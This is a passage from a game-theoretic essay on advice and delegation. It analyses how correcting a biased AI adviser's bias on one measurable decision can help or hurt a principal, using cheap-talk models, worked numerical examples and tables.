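Partial correction changes the biases to (0, b). Sarıtaş and colleagues analyze the case where one bias is zero and the other is 0.3. The agent reveals the state on which it has no bias and says nothing about the other, because advice on a single decision conveys no information once the bias reaches 1/4. The principal's loss is 0 on the first decision and 1/12 on the second.

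The expected total is the same as before, but all of the error now falls on the matter the developers could not measure. For example, if the states are 0.3 and 0.8, the uncorrected agent reports a difference of −0.5, and the principal chooses 0.25 and 0.75. The corrected agent reports that θ1 is 0.3, and the principal chooses 0.3 and 0.5.

Whether the correction helps her depends on how much she cares about each matter. Suppose she weights her squared errors on the two matters by w1 and w2. The weights don't change her best response to any message, because she still chooses the average state on each matter. Her loss is (w1 + w2)/24 before the correction and w2/12 after it, so the correction hurts her exactly when w2 is greater than w1. Her loss rises by half if the second matter is three times as important as the first, and halves if the first is three times as important as the second.

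### Why the agent can no longer compare the two matters

When the agent reports the difference, the principal's two decisions always add up to 1, so the report affects only the gap between them. If it reports d′ when the true difference is d, multiplying out the squared losses gives

agent's loss = ½[d′ − d − (b1 − b2)]² + terms that do not depend on the report.

This is the one-decision model again, with d as the state and b1 − b2 as the bias. When the biases are equal, the agent's incentives to exaggerate the two projects' needs cancel out, and it reports d truthfully. Removing b1 leaves a bias of −b on the difference, so the agent wants the second project to seem needier relative to the first and understates d by b. As in the one-decision model, the principal can't fix this by adding b back.

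The agent can still make a coarse report if the bias is small enough. The simplest is whether θ1 exceeds θ2 by more than some margin α. A formula from Chakraborty and Harbaugh for two unequal biases gives the margin that keeps the agent honest:

α(1 + 3α − α²) / [3(1 + 2α − α²)] = b.

At b = 1/4 the margin is 0.57, and θ1 exceeds θ2 by at least that much in about 9% of cases. At b = 0.4 the margin is 0.84, and the share of cases falls to about 1%. At b = 1/2 the margin reaches 1, the largest possible difference, so the agent can no longer make even this two-way comparison.

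The principal would not want the comparison anyway. At b = 1/4 it leaves her with a total loss of 0.141, against 0.083 if she asks only about θ1. She can't combine the two, because once she knows θ1, a comparison is only a claim about θ2.

*Strategic information transmission despite conflict* shows that, on the uniform square, an agent with any bias can credibly reveal something with a two-message report. Once the bias on the first matter is removed, however, such a report may be almost entirely about that matter. With biases (0, 1), for example, the agent can credibly say whether θ1 is above or below 0.715 + 0.141θ2. The principal then estimates θ1 at 0.89 if the agent says "above" and 0.39 if it says "below", while her estimates of θ2 are 0.45 and 0.52 respectively.

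The principal does worse still if she doesn't know about the correction and keeps believing the agent's reports of the difference. At b = 0.3, her loss on each matter rises from 0.042 to 0.064. Her decisions get worse even on the first matter, where the agent is no longer biased, because she infers θ1 from a report that the agent has distorted to influence her decision about θ2.

### When the correction helps

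If b is below 1/4, the corrected agent can reveal θ1 exactly and also report which interval θ2 lies in. If the uncorrected agent advised on each matter separately, the correction halves the principal's loss, as in the earlier example with b = 0.1, without making the advice on θ2 worse.

The table gives the principal's total loss for a range of biases. Before the correction, she uses either separate interval reports or the exact difference, whichever is better. The last column shows how much more important the second matter must be than the first for the correction to hurt her.

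| Bias b | Loss with biases (b, b) | Loss with biases (0, b) | Correction hurts if w2/w1 is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.016 | never hurts |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.031 | never hurts |
| 0.15 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 or more | 0.083 | 0.083 | 1 |

The correction can hurt the principal once b exceeds 0.144, where the exact difference becomes the better report for the uncorrected agent. Above that point, her loss on the second matter is 1/24 before the correction, and interval reports on θ2 leave her with a larger loss. For b between 0.144 and 1/4, the correction hurts her if w2/w1 is above 1/(24b² − ½).

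### Normal states

With independent normal states of equal variance σ², the agent reveals the coordinate at right angles to its bias vector, and the principal's total loss depends only on the vector's length. Removing the 3 from biases (3, 4) shortens the vector from 5 to 4 and lowers her loss by a negligible amount, leaving it at almost exactly σ², as before. The agent could report the remaining coordinate in intervals, but at these lengths the true value would fall outside the top interval less than once in 10^15 cases.

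The correction does change how the loss is divided between the two matters. Her remaining error lies along the bias vector, so each matter's share of the loss is its squared bias divided by the squared length of the vector. With biases (3, 4), the loss is 0.36σ² on the first matter and 0.64σ² on the second. After the correction, with biases (0, 4), the losses are 0 and σ². The weighted loss rises by 0.36σ²(w2 − w1), so the correction again hurts her exactly when w2 is greater than w1. For large biases this holds for any ratio of b1 to b2, since the ratio affects only the 0.36.

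The shortening matters more when the biases are smaller. Suppose that σ = 1, the biases are (0.3, 0.4), and the agent reports the biased coordinate in two intervals. Removing the first bias reduces the total loss from 0.66 to 0.58 but raises the loss on the second matter from 0.42 to 0.58. The correction therefore hurts a principal who gives the second matter more than about 1.5 times the weight of the first.

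The same pattern appears with many matters. Kazıklı and colleagues proved that, with n independent normal states of equal variance, the agent can reveal everything except its position along the bias vector. Suppose there are ten matters with a bias of 3σ on each. The principal's loss is σ²/10 on each matter, or σ² in total. If training removes the bias on five of them, her loss is σ²/5 on each of the other five. If it removes nine, her loss on the tenth is σ². Her total loss therefore barely changes until training removes the last bias, when it drops to zero.

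### Biases that were unequal to begin with

With uniform states, exactly equal biases are a special case that favours the uncorrected agent. Kazıklı and colleagues determined when an agent can exactly reveal some weighted combination of two independent states with the same distribution. If the biases are equal, it can do so only when the distribution is symmetric about its mean. If they are unequal in size and neither is zero, it can do so only when the states are normally distributed. If one bias is zero, it can always reveal the state on that dimension. The corrected agent's advice on the first matter is therefore credible under much weaker assumptions, and the principal can believe it without knowing the size of the residual bias.

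If the biases are slightly unequal, the agent has to report θ1 − θ2 more coarsely. With biases (1.1, 1) and uniform states, it can say which of three intervals contains the difference, with boundaries at about −0.71 and −0.20. The principal's loss is 0.056 on each matter, or 0.112 in total. Removing the first bias reduces the total to 0.083, and hurts her only if the second matter is more than about twice as important to her as the first.

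The correction can also hurt the principal when the biases are very unequal. With biases (1, 1/4), the tilted comparison from the previous section leaves her with a loss of 0.083 on the first matter and 0.042 on the second. Training that removes the larger bias reduces her loss on the first matter to 0 but doubles it on the second. This happens because the agent's extreme bias on the first matter had made its claims about the second credible. The correction would therefore hurt a principal who considers the second matter more than twice as important as the first.

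Detailed comparisons remain credible whatever the ratio between the biases if the states are normally distributed, or if the agent has transparent motives and linear preferences, as in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's later model.

### Matters the principal can already judge

Developers can correct an agent's bias only on matters where they can check its answers, and a principal may need little advice on those. If so, perfect advice on the corrected matter is worth little and seems unlikely to make up for losing information about the other.

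The strength of this objection depends on when she can check θ1. If she already knows θ1 when she decides, an honest comparison from the uncorrected agent would tell her about θ2, so the agent will distort it. With b at least 1/4 and uniform states, she learns nothing about θ2 before or after the correction, so the correction doesn't affect the advice she gets. The correction can do harm if she learns θ1 only after deciding, as developers often do when they train an agent on past cases whose outcomes they now know. In that case the uncorrected agent's comparisons were informative, and losing them hurts her if the first matter is the less important one.

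Partial knowledge of one state also makes the uncorrected agent's comparisons less reliable. Suppose both states are normal with variance 1, both biases equal b, and public information then halves the variance of θ1. The principal's estimate of θ1 + θ2 then falls by a third of whatever difference θ1 − θ2 the agent reports. An agent that wants both decisions higher will therefore understate the difference, by 0.6b on average if the principal believes the report. Kazıklı and colleagues give a condition under which exact reports remain credible with normal states. When the states are independent and neither bias is zero, the condition requires equal variances. The corrected agent's report on θ1 is credible whatever the variances.

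Chakraborty and Harbaugh point out that the principal's private information can cause similar trouble. A professor who expects her stronger candidate to interview well may rank the weaker one higher, in the hope that both get jobs. They add that with enough matters, the agent can still credibly sort them into two groups.

### Which equilibrium the parties play

Each of these comparisons assumes a particular equilibrium, and there are usually several. If b is at least 1/4, the states are uniformly distributed, and the agent reveals θ1 after the correction, the effect of the correction depends on what the agent said before it.

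| Uncorrected agent reports | Loss on each matter | Total loss | Correction to (0, b) hurts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.167 | never |
| Which state is larger | 0.056 | 0.111 | w2 is more than 2w1 |
| The exact difference | 0.042 | 0.083 | w2 is more than w1 |

The correction is most likely to hurt a principal who benefited most from the uncorrected agent, and it can only help one who ignored the agent's advice because she knew it was biased.

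For large biases, we can show that no other equilibrium would change the result. Take any two messages that the agent uses, and let u and u′ be the principal's pairs of estimates after each. Kazıklı and colleagues proved that

2|b · (u − u′)| ≤ |u − u′|²,

where b · (u − u′) is the gap between the two pairs in the total weighted by the biases. If the gap were larger, the agent would sometimes gain by sending the wrong message.

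With biases (b, b) and states between 0 and 1, the sum of the two estimates can therefore vary by at most 1/b across messages. When b is large, her estimates must add up to almost the same number whatever the agent says, so her loss on each matter can't be much below 1/24. With biases (0, b), her estimate of θ2 can vary by at most b − √(b² − 1) when b is greater than 1. At b = 5 this is 0.10, so her loss on the second matter is close to 1/12 in every equilibrium. If she gets the best equilibrium in both cases, the correction hurts her when w2 exceeds w1 by more than a margin that shrinks as b grows. For biases between 1/4 and about 1, the inequality is too weak to determine the threshold, and an equilibrium with a more complicated set of messages might move it.

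The parties may also fail to reach the best equilibrium. Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues studied this for a single state in *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (2020). When the state is normally distributed, there is exactly one equilibrium for each number of intervals, and both parties prefer equilibria with more intervals. If the two take turns adjusting to each other, they converge to the equilibrium with the number of intervals they started with. This suggests that an agent and principal who are used to comparisons might not switch to direct reports on θ1 on their own after a correction.

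Learning may not lead to an equilibrium. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) analyses a sender that learns by reinforcement and a sophisticated but short-sighted receiver, and concludes that they never reach a stable language if their preferences are misaligned. This might favour correcting the bias on one dimension, since their preferences would then be fully aligned there. But the result doesn't establish what happens when they agree on one dimension and disagree on another.

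Language models acting as biased advisers did not play an equilibrium either. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a state between 0 and 1, a bias and a payoff rule, and asked them to send a message to a decision-maker. The models mostly reported the state plus the bias. They revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows, and telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The reasoning models could reason strategically, however. When a prompt told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, they stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did.

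Correcting an agent's bias on one matter can worsen its advice on the other only if the agent adapts its reports to how the principal uses them. If it reports θ1 + b1 and θ2 + b2 regardless of how she responds, the correction can't hurt her. If she knows the biases, she can subtract them and lose nothing, with or without the correction. If she takes the reports at face value, she loses b1² + b2², and the correction removes b1². The experiment used a single state and a bias set by the prompt, so a model that acquired its bias in training might behave differently.

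## Advice when the dimensions are correlated

The comparisons so far assumed independent states, so a report on one matter gave the principal no information about the other. The matters that one agent handles are rarely independent. If two building projects use the same steel, a high cost on the first makes a high cost on the second more likely, so a principal who hears about the first project will adjust both budgets. An agent that wants too much money for the second project therefore has a reason to mislead her about the first, even if it agrees with her completely on what the first should get.

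### How a bias on one matter distorts reports on another

Let θ1 and θ2 be normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, and let training have left the agent with biases (0, b2). Suppose the principal believes whatever number m the agent reports for θ1. She sets the first decision at m. She also sets the second at rm, because that is the average of θ2 when θ1 equals m. The agent's loss is therefore

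(m − θ1)² + (rm − θ2 − b2)²,

and the report that minimises it is

m = (θ1 + rθ2 + rb2)/(1 + r²).

For any given θ1, the average of θ2 is rθ1, so the agent overstates θ1 on average by

rb2/(1 + r²).

With r = 0.5 and b2 = 1, the average overstatement is 0.4. If the correlation is negative, the agent understates θ1 instead.

A principal who took these reports at face value would lose 0.28 on the first matter and 0.52 on the second. Her total loss of 0.80 would be far below the 2 she loses without advice (1 on each matter), and slightly above the 0.75 she would lose with truthful reports of θ1, all of it on the second matter. But she would not keep taking the reports at face value, and if she subtracted 0.4 from them, the adviser would exaggerate more and she would then subtract more, as in the one-decision model.

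The agent can still give some coarse advice. With r = 0.5 and b2 = 1, the agent can credibly say whether θ1 + θ2 is below about −2.5, which happens 7% of the time. The principal sets both decisions at −1.64 if it is and at 0.13 if it is not, and her loss is 0.79 on each. With independent states she would have learned θ1 exactly, so correlation raises her loss on the first decision from 0 to 0.79, even though the agent has no bias there.

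### Why advice disappears when the remaining bias is large

Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, derived a general limit on communication from this observation. They start from the idea that communication on one dimension often reveals information about others. The 2004 working paper behind the article fixes the direction of the bias and lets its length grow. The states lie in a bounded region, the prior can be any distribution with positive density there, and the principal always chooses the average state given what she has heard.

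As the bias grows, the agent's preferences approach a lexicographic order. The agent cares first about the contested dimension, the one along its bias, and wants the decision there to be as high as possible. Only when two messages lead to the same decision on that dimension does it consider the dimension of agreement, where it prefers the decision nearer the truth. This roughly describes a partially corrected agent with a large residual bias, whose contested dimension is the second matter and whose dimension of agreement is the first.

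Such an agent always sends a message that produces the highest available estimate of θ2, so all messages in use must leave the principal with the same estimate of θ2. Her estimates average out to the prior mean, so this shared estimate must equal the prior mean. The agent then picks the message whose estimate of θ1 is closest to the truth. Each message therefore covers an interval of θ1, and each boundary lies midway between the estimates on either side. But θ2 must also average its prior mean within every interval, and correlation usually prevents that. If θ2 tends to rise with θ1, its average in the lowest interval is below the prior mean, so the agent would never send the message for that interval, and the only equilibrium is babbling.

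There are exceptions when the dependence is less regular. Suppose θ1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and the average of θ2 given θ1 is 4θ1(1 − θ1), so θ2 tends to be highest when θ1 is near 1/2. The agent can credibly say whether θ1 is above or below 1/2, because the principal estimates θ2 at 2/3 in both cases, and her estimates of θ1, 1/4 and 3/4, are equally far from 1/2.

If the average of θ2 also has a slight upward tilt of 0.1(θ1 − 1/2), the estimate of θ2 is 0.05 higher after "above" than after "below", so the agent always says "above". Moving the boundary to 0.5375 makes the two estimates of θ2 equal again. But the estimates of θ1 are then 0.269 and 0.769, whose midpoint is 0.519, so an agent that sees θ1 = 0.53 will say "above" when it should say "below". No boundary both makes the estimates of θ2 equal and lies at the midpoint of the estimates of θ1.

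Levy and Razin prove that this is normally the case. They call an equilibrium influential if at least two messages lead to different decisions. The midpoint condition depends only on the distribution of θ1, while the condition on θ2 also depends on how the average of θ2 varies with θ1. A small change in the prior can alter the second condition but not the first, so boundaries that satisfied both no longer do. Levy and Razin therefore call influential equilibria non-generic, meaning that they depend on coincidences that a slight change in the prior removes. Without such a coincidence, no influential equilibrium exists once the bias exceeds a certain length. The proof has to rule out influential equilibria with any number of messages, because with several dimensions an equilibrium with many messages can exist when one with two does not.

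Independence between the states, as in the previous section, is one of these coincidences. The average of θ2 is then the same for every θ1, so any set of intervals meets the second condition, and the agent can report θ1 exactly.

These results take the limit of squared losses. The article's appendix, *Supplement to "On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk"* (Levy and Razin, 2007), extends them to unbounded states and to a wide family of single-peaked preferences, in which the agent's loss grows with the distance from its ideal on each dimension. Under mild conditions on its curvature, any such preference behaves like the lexicographic one once the conflict is large. If the average of the contested state crosses its overall mean k times as the agreed state rises, then for a large enough bias at most k decisions account for all but an arbitrarily small share of cases.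 In the example with the hump, k is 2, which matches the two messages found there. With correlated normal states, the average of θ2 is a straight line, so k is 1 and the principal almost always takes the same decision whatever the state.

The theorem does not give a value for the threshold, and below that value advice can be quite robust. For independent uniform states and biases (0.4, 0.3), Levy and Razin computed a two-way comparison of the two matters that survives small changes in the prior, the biases and the weights, so slight correlation would not destroy it.

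### Agents that care only about the contested matter

Chakraborty and Harbaugh found that an agent with transparent motives can always say something credible about several matters, whatever the prior, even if the states are correlated. This seems to contradict Levy and Razin, whose agent also puts the contested dimension first. The results differ because only Levy and Razin's agent has preferences that depend on the state, and the normal example shows how much this matters.

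An agent that wants the second decision to be high and is indifferent to the first can report θ1 − rθ2 exactly. That combination is uncorrelated with θ2, so the principal's estimate of θ2 stays at 0 whatever number she hears, and the agent gains nothing by lying. The principal's best estimate of θ1 is the reported number. With r = 0.5, her loss on the first decision falls from 1 to 0.25.

A partially corrected agent wants the same first decision as the principal. If every report leaves the second decision at 0, the agent reports θ1 rather than θ1 − rθ2, because it wants the first decision to equal θ1. This would be even better for the principal on the first decision, but if she knows that the report is θ1, she also learns something about θ2. She then sets the second decision to r times the report, and the agent starts to inflate its report. The advice fails because the agent shares her aim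 on the first decision, so an agent trained to be indifferent to that decision would be more credible.

An agent with a moderate aversion to lying would still give useful advice, but how strong the aversion must be depends on what the principal asks. If she asks for θ1 and believes the answer, the agent's average gain from misreporting is r²(1 − r² + b2²)/(1 + r²), which grows with the square of the residual bias b2. If she asks for θ1 − rθ2 and leaves the second decision at 0, the average gain is r², however large the bias. With r = 0.1 and b2 = 5, these gains are 0.26 and 0.01. A much weaker aversion to lying is therefore enough for the second question, though the principal must know r to use the answer.

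When the conflict is large, the principal can also improve communication by committing in advance to decisions that all lie along the dimension of agreement, as Levy and Razin point out. Here she would fix the second decision at 0 and let only the first respond to advice. The agent would then report θ1 truthfully, and the principal's losses on the two decisions would be 0 and 1, the same as with independent states and a large residual bias. An organisation can get the same result without a formal commitment by giving the second decision to someone who never sees the report on the first.

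### One fact behind two decisions

Correlation is strongest when both decisions depend on the same fact. For example, a demand forecast may determine both how much a firm produces and how many people it hires. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) analysed a small version of this problem. A sender knows which of two states holds, and each of two receivers chooses between two actions, one suited to each state. In private, a receiver can believe the sender only if the sender gains in both states when that receiver acts on the truth. In public, a positive combined gain from the two receivers in each state is enough. A sender who would be honest with each receiver alone will therefore be honest with both together, but the converse does not hold.

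In one of their examples, a firm wants bond raters to think that its profits are high and its union to think that they are low. Suppose that when profits are high, the firm gains 3 if the raters realise it and loses 2 if the union does. When profits are low, it loses 1 if the raters realise it and gains 3 if the union does. Neither audience could believe what the firm says in private. Telling the truth in public gains the firm 1 when profits are high and 2 when they are low, so both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

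Now suppose somebody corrects only the firm's dealings with the raters, so that it gains 1 whenever they learn the truth, in either state. Honesty in public is then worth 1 − 2 = −1 when profits are high. The firm would therefore claim low profits in both states, and nobody, including the raters, would learn anything from a public statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, because one audience destroys the credibility the sender would have with the other.

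Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, carried the idea over to the model with a uniform state and squared losses. Their two receivers take one decision each after hearing the same message. A single principal who takes both decisions is in the same position. Her best estimate of θ, call it a, is the right choice for each of them, so the agent's loss is

(a − θ − b1)² + (a − θ − b2)² = 2(a − θ − b̄)² + (b1 − b2)²/2,

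where b̄ = (b1 + b2)/2 is its average bias. The last term doesn't depend on the report. The agent therefore acts like an adviser on a single decision with bias b̄, and the interval results of the one-decision model apply with b̄ in place of b. Advice is possible if the average bias is below 1/4 in size, and complete if it is zero. Goltsman and Pavlov note that the same mathematics describes one receiver whose own bias is uncertain. An agent that does not know which of two decisions its estimate will feed would likewise act on the average.

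Partial correction changes the average, and the advice on both decisions changes with it.

| Biases before | Average | Loss on each decision | Biases after | Average | Loss on each decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.083 | (0, 0.3) | 0.15 | 0.043 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.083 | (0, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.083 |
| (0.3, −0.3) | 0 | 0 | (0, −0.3) | −0.15 | 0.043 |
| (0.3, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.031 | (0, −0.1) | −0.05 | 0.016 |

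In the first row, training on the first decision makes advice possible on both. If the principal asked only about the second decision, a bias of 0.3 would rule out any advice, but the corrected agent also wants to get the first decision right, and this restrains it. In the second row, the residual bias is too large for this to work, so the principal can't believe anything the agent tells her, even though they agree completely about the first decision.

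In the third row, correcting one bias does harm. An agent that wants one decision 0.3 too high and the other 0.3 too low gains nothing overall by shading its report in either direction, so it reveals θ exactly. Removing either bias gives the agent a reason to shade, and the principal then gets only a coarse report. When the first bias is removed, the loss on the first decision therefore rises from 0 to 0.043, even though the agent is now unbiased there.

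If the two biases have the same sign, removing either one brings the average closer to zero, so the advice cannot get worse. If they have opposite signs, removing one moves the average farther from zero unless the removed bias was more than twice the size of the remaining one, as in the fourth row of the table, where it was three times the size.

Goltsman and Pavlov also let the agent care more about one decision than the other. With squared losses, the agent then acts on the weighted average of its biases. If the corrected agent in the first row gives the first decision four times the weight of the second, its effective bias is 0.06 and the loss on each decision is 0.019. Training that makes an agent care more about the measured decision would therefore limit the contamination. If the agent still cared mostly about the unmeasured decision after training, the correction would have almost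 no effect.

Separating the decisions can also help here. If two people decide and the agent speaks to each in private, an agent with biases (0, 0.3) tells the first everything and the second nothing credible. The total loss is 0.083, compared with 0.087 from a shared report. For residual biases between 1/4 and about 0.289, the shared report has the lower total loss. Combining public and private reports can do better than either alone. In an example from Goltsman and Pavlov, restated here for biases (0, 1/4), the agent tells both decision-makers whether θ is above or below 0.27 and, if it is below, tells the first the exact value. The total loss is 0.067, compared with 0.073 with only a shared report and 0.083 with only private ones. The public announcement prevents the agent from telling one person "high" and the other "low". However, separation removes mutual discipline, so with biases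 (0.3, −0.3) neither person could believe the agent in private.

### Between independent states and a single fact

Cases between the two extremes can be modeled with standard normal states θ1 and θ2 that have correlation r. Let S = (θ1 + θ2)/√2 and D = (θ1 − θ2)/√2. These are independent, with variances 1 + r and 1 − r. The agent's biases on them are (b1 + b2)/√2 and (b1 − b2)/√2, so the agent can advise on S and D as two separate one-decision problems. When r is close to 1, nearly all the uncertainty is about S, and only the average bias matters, as in the case of a single fact.

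Reducing the agent's biases from (b, b) to (0, b) halves its bias on the sum S and creates a bias on the difference D, where it had none. Whether this helps depends on whether the principal is more uncertain about S or D. The table gives her loss on each decision when the agent reports which of two intervals each of S and D falls in, or the exact value where it has no bias.

| Correlation r | Biases (1, 1) | Biases (1, −1) | After correction to (0, 1) or (0, −1) |
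|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| −0.8 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Correction improves both decisions when the states move together and the biases push the same way, or when the states move in opposite directions and the biases push in opposite directions. In the other two cases it makes both decisions much worse, so it hurts the principal however she weights them, which is not true when the states are independent.

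According to the supplement, as the residual bias b grows, the corrected agent's advice becomes almost worthless for any nonzero correlation, and the loss on each decision approaches 1. Before the correction, an agent with exactly equal biases could still reveal the difference between the states, which left a loss of (1 + r)/2 on each decision. The correction therefore raises both losses to about 1, from 0.75 at r = 0.5 and from 0.25 at r = −0.5. An agent with large biases of unequal size could credibly reveal almost nothing even before the correction, so for most principals facing a very biased agent, correcting one dimension neither improves nor damages the advice.

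All of this assumes that the principal knows r and the direction of the residual bias. She cannot learn either from past cases in which she observed θ1 but never θ2.

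## Delegating two decisions that depend on one fact

When one fact bears on two decisions and the principal stays free to act on what she hears, the quality of the advice depends only on the agent's average bias. A principal who can commit can also limit how far apart the two decisions may be by offering the agent a menu of pairs of decisions. *Optimal delegation with multi-dimensional decisions* (Koessler and Martimort, 2012) derives the best such menu, and the 2008 working paper behind it also examines what happens when a different principal controls each decision. These results bear on partial correction because, when training has corrected the agent on only one decision, the best menu puts some error back on that decision.

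### The incentive constraint

As in the model of advice on a shared fact, the principal wants both decisions to equal θ, and the agent wants them to equal θ + b1 and θ + b2. But now the principal commits to a menu before the agent chooses from it. Nobody can make payments.

In Koessler and Martimort's version, the agent's ideal is θ on both decisions, and the principal's ideals are θ + δ1 and θ + δ2, with both δs positive. To convert it to this one, we subtract δ1 from the first decision and δ2 from the second, which puts the principal's ideal at θ and the agent's below it. We then reverse the scale, so that high states become low ones and the agent's ideal lies above the principal's. The δs then equal the bs, floors become caps, and the losses stay the same.

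Choosing from a menu amounts to reporting a state and getting the pair of decisions that the principal has assigned to it, a1(θ) and a2(θ). For the agent to report truthfully, a slight lie must not help it, which requires

a1′(θ)[a1(θ) − θ − b1] + a2′(θ)[a2(θ) − θ − b2] = 0,

where a1′ and a2′ are the rates at which the decisions change with the report. The sum of the decisions must also not fall as the state rises.

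With one decision, the constraint requires a single product to be zero, so the decision must either equal the agent's ideal or not respond to the report. This is why the agent gets full discretion below a cap. With two decisions, only the sum of two products must be zero, so one can offset the other. The principal can then let both decisions respond to the report without giving the agent its ideal on either, provided that the agent would lose on one decision what it would gain on the other by exaggerating.

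### The gap between the decisions as a price

The calculation becomes simpler if we replace the two decisions with their average, M = (a1 + a2)/2, and the gap between them, g = a2 − a1. Writing b̄ for the average bias, we get

agent's loss = 2(M − θ − b̄)² + ½[g − (b2 − b1)]²

principal's loss = 2(M − θ)² + ½g².

The state appears only in the terms that contain the average, M. The agent wants the second decision to exceed the first by b2 − b1, and any given departure from that gap lowers its payoff by the same amount in every state. The principal can therefore attach a different gap to each average, making some averages less attractive to the agent. Koessler and Martimort call the gap a costly screening device, meaning that it leads agents with different information to choose different options.

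Unlike a fee, a gap doesn't transfer the agent's loss to the principal. But the principal wants a gap of zero, so a small move away from zero barely lowers her payoff. Suppose the biases are (0, 0.3), so the agent wants a gap of 0.3. Moving the gap from 0 to −0.02 lowers the principal's payoff by 0.0002 and the agent's by 0.0062, about thirty times as much. Since the agent wants the average to be higher than the principal does, the principal should pair higher averages with gaps the agent likes less.

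When the biases are equal, this advantage disappears, and the principal can do no better than to cap each decision separately. Both parties want a gap of zero, so a gap hurts her as much as it hurts the agent. It then has the same effect as a fair gamble between two values of a single decision, and Goltsman and colleagues showed that gambles cannot improve on a cap.

Delegation is strictly valuable whenever the biases differ, however large they are. With biases of 0.5 and 1, for example, neither decision would be worth delegating alone, and a principal who fixes both at 1/2 loses 0.167. If she instead lets the agent choose between the pairs (0.40, 0.55) and (0.60, 0.45), her loss falls to 0.154. The second pair has a higher total, which the agent likes, but it puts the second decision below the first when the agent wants it 0.5 above. An agent that sees θ = 1/2 is indifferent, since its ideal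 is (1, 1.5) and both pairs give it a loss of 1.2625. In higher states it cares more about the total and takes the second pair, and in lower states it takes the first.

This works for any unequal biases. A small difference between the two averages gives her a gain proportional to that difference, while the gap needed to keep the agent honest causes her a loss proportional to its square, so a small enough difference always leaves her better off.

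### The best menu

In the best menu, each state leads to a different pair of decisions, whereas a cap produces the same decision in every state where it binds. The agent never gets its ideal pair. Koessler and Martimort needed the calculus of variations to find this menu because what the agent gives up enters the principal's loss non-linearly. They describe the solution as a curve that satisfies a differential equation. As the state rises, the average of the two decisions rises and the gap between them moves steadily away from the one the agent prefers.

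If both biases are positive and unequal, then near both ends of the range the more biased decision on the curve falls as the state rises. Both decisions are below the agent's ideal there, so letting the less biased one rise with the report rewards exaggeration, and lowering the more biased one cancels that reward.

A much simpler menu comes close to the best one when the biases are similar. The principal requires the two decisions to be equal and at most 1 − b̄. In their own notation, this is a straight line along which the two decisions stay δ2 − δ1 apart, with a floor. The agent then faces a one-decision problem in which its bias is b̄, so the principal's total loss is

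2(b̄² − 4b̄³/3).

Koessler and Martimort proved that this exceeds the lowest possible loss by less than 1.5(b2 − b1)², in the units used here. With biases of 0.30 and 0.25, the excess is below 0.004, against a loss of about 0.096. When the biases are very different, the bound is too loose to be useful, so we have to calculate the excess directly.

### Correcting one of two equal biases

Suppose an agent has biases (0.3, 0.3) and training removes the first. Before the correction, the principal does best by capping each decision at 0.7. She loses 0.054 on each, or 0.108 in total.

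After the correction, the principal does better with the equal-decisions rule and a cap of 0.85 than by letting the agent make the first decision freely and keeping the cap on the second. Her loss is 0.018 on each decision under the equal-decisions rule, or 0.036 in total. Under the other policy, it is 0 on the first decision and still 0.054 on the second.

Koessler and Martimort's working paper assumes that both biases are positive, and (0, 0.3) is the limiting case, but it is easy to check that the rule works there. If both decisions equal a, the agent's loss is

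(a − θ)² + (a − θ − 0.3)² = 2(a − θ − 0.15)² + 0.045.

The agent sets both decisions at θ + 0.15, or at 0.85 if that is lower. In states up to 0.7, they are 0.15 too high. As the state rises from 0.7 to 1, they go from 0.15 too high to 0.15 too low. The loss on each decision is 0.7 × 0.15² + 0.3³/12 = 0.018.

With separate menus, the error in low states is 0 on the first decision and 0.3 on the second. The rule makes both errors 0.15, which leaves their sum unchanged but halves the sum of their squares. The agent has no bias on the first decision and wants to get it right, so it makes a second decision closer to the one the principal wants.

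She can improve on the rule without making it much more complicated. For example, once both decisions have reached 0.85, she can let the agent raise only the first one further. The agent will then set the first decision at θ when θ is above 0.85, and the total loss falls to 0.035. She can reduce the loss to 0.031 by tilting the line, so that the second decision must equal 0.15 plus 0.7 times the first, and the first may not exceed 1. The gap is then 0.15 when the first decision is 0 and −0.15 when it is 1, so the agent must accept a worse gap to get a higher average.

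The best menu overall has a loss of about 0.029, with 0.013 from the first decision and 0.016 from the second. It runs from the pair (0, 0.21) in the lowest state, through (0.5, 0.5) when θ is 0.36, to (1, 0.79) in the highest state.

The table repeats the comparison for other values of the bias b. Solving Koessler and Martimort's equations numerically gives the last column.

| Bias b | Biases (b, b), best menu | Biases (0, b), separate menus | Biases (0, b), equal decisions | Biases (0, b), best menu |
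|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| 0.3 | 0.108 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.149 | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.060 |

For small b, linking the decisions halves the loss that remains after the correction. The equal-decisions rule is better than separate menus until the residual bias reaches 1/2. Beyond that, it worsens the first decision more than it improves the second, but the best linked menu still does much better than separate menus.

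When both decisions depend on one fact, correcting one of two equal biases never hurts a principal who can commit, however she weights the decisions, because she can always let the agent choose the first freely and leave the rules for the second unchanged. The weights do affect how she should link the decisions. If she fixes the gap between them and sets no cap, the two errors add up to 0.3, and the size of the gap determines how that total is divided. If she requires the first decision to be 0.3 above the second, the agent sets the second exactly right in every state, and the whole error falls on the first. A principal who cares mostly about the second, unmeasured decision can therefore have it made almost perfectly, but this makes the decision that training had corrected less accurate.

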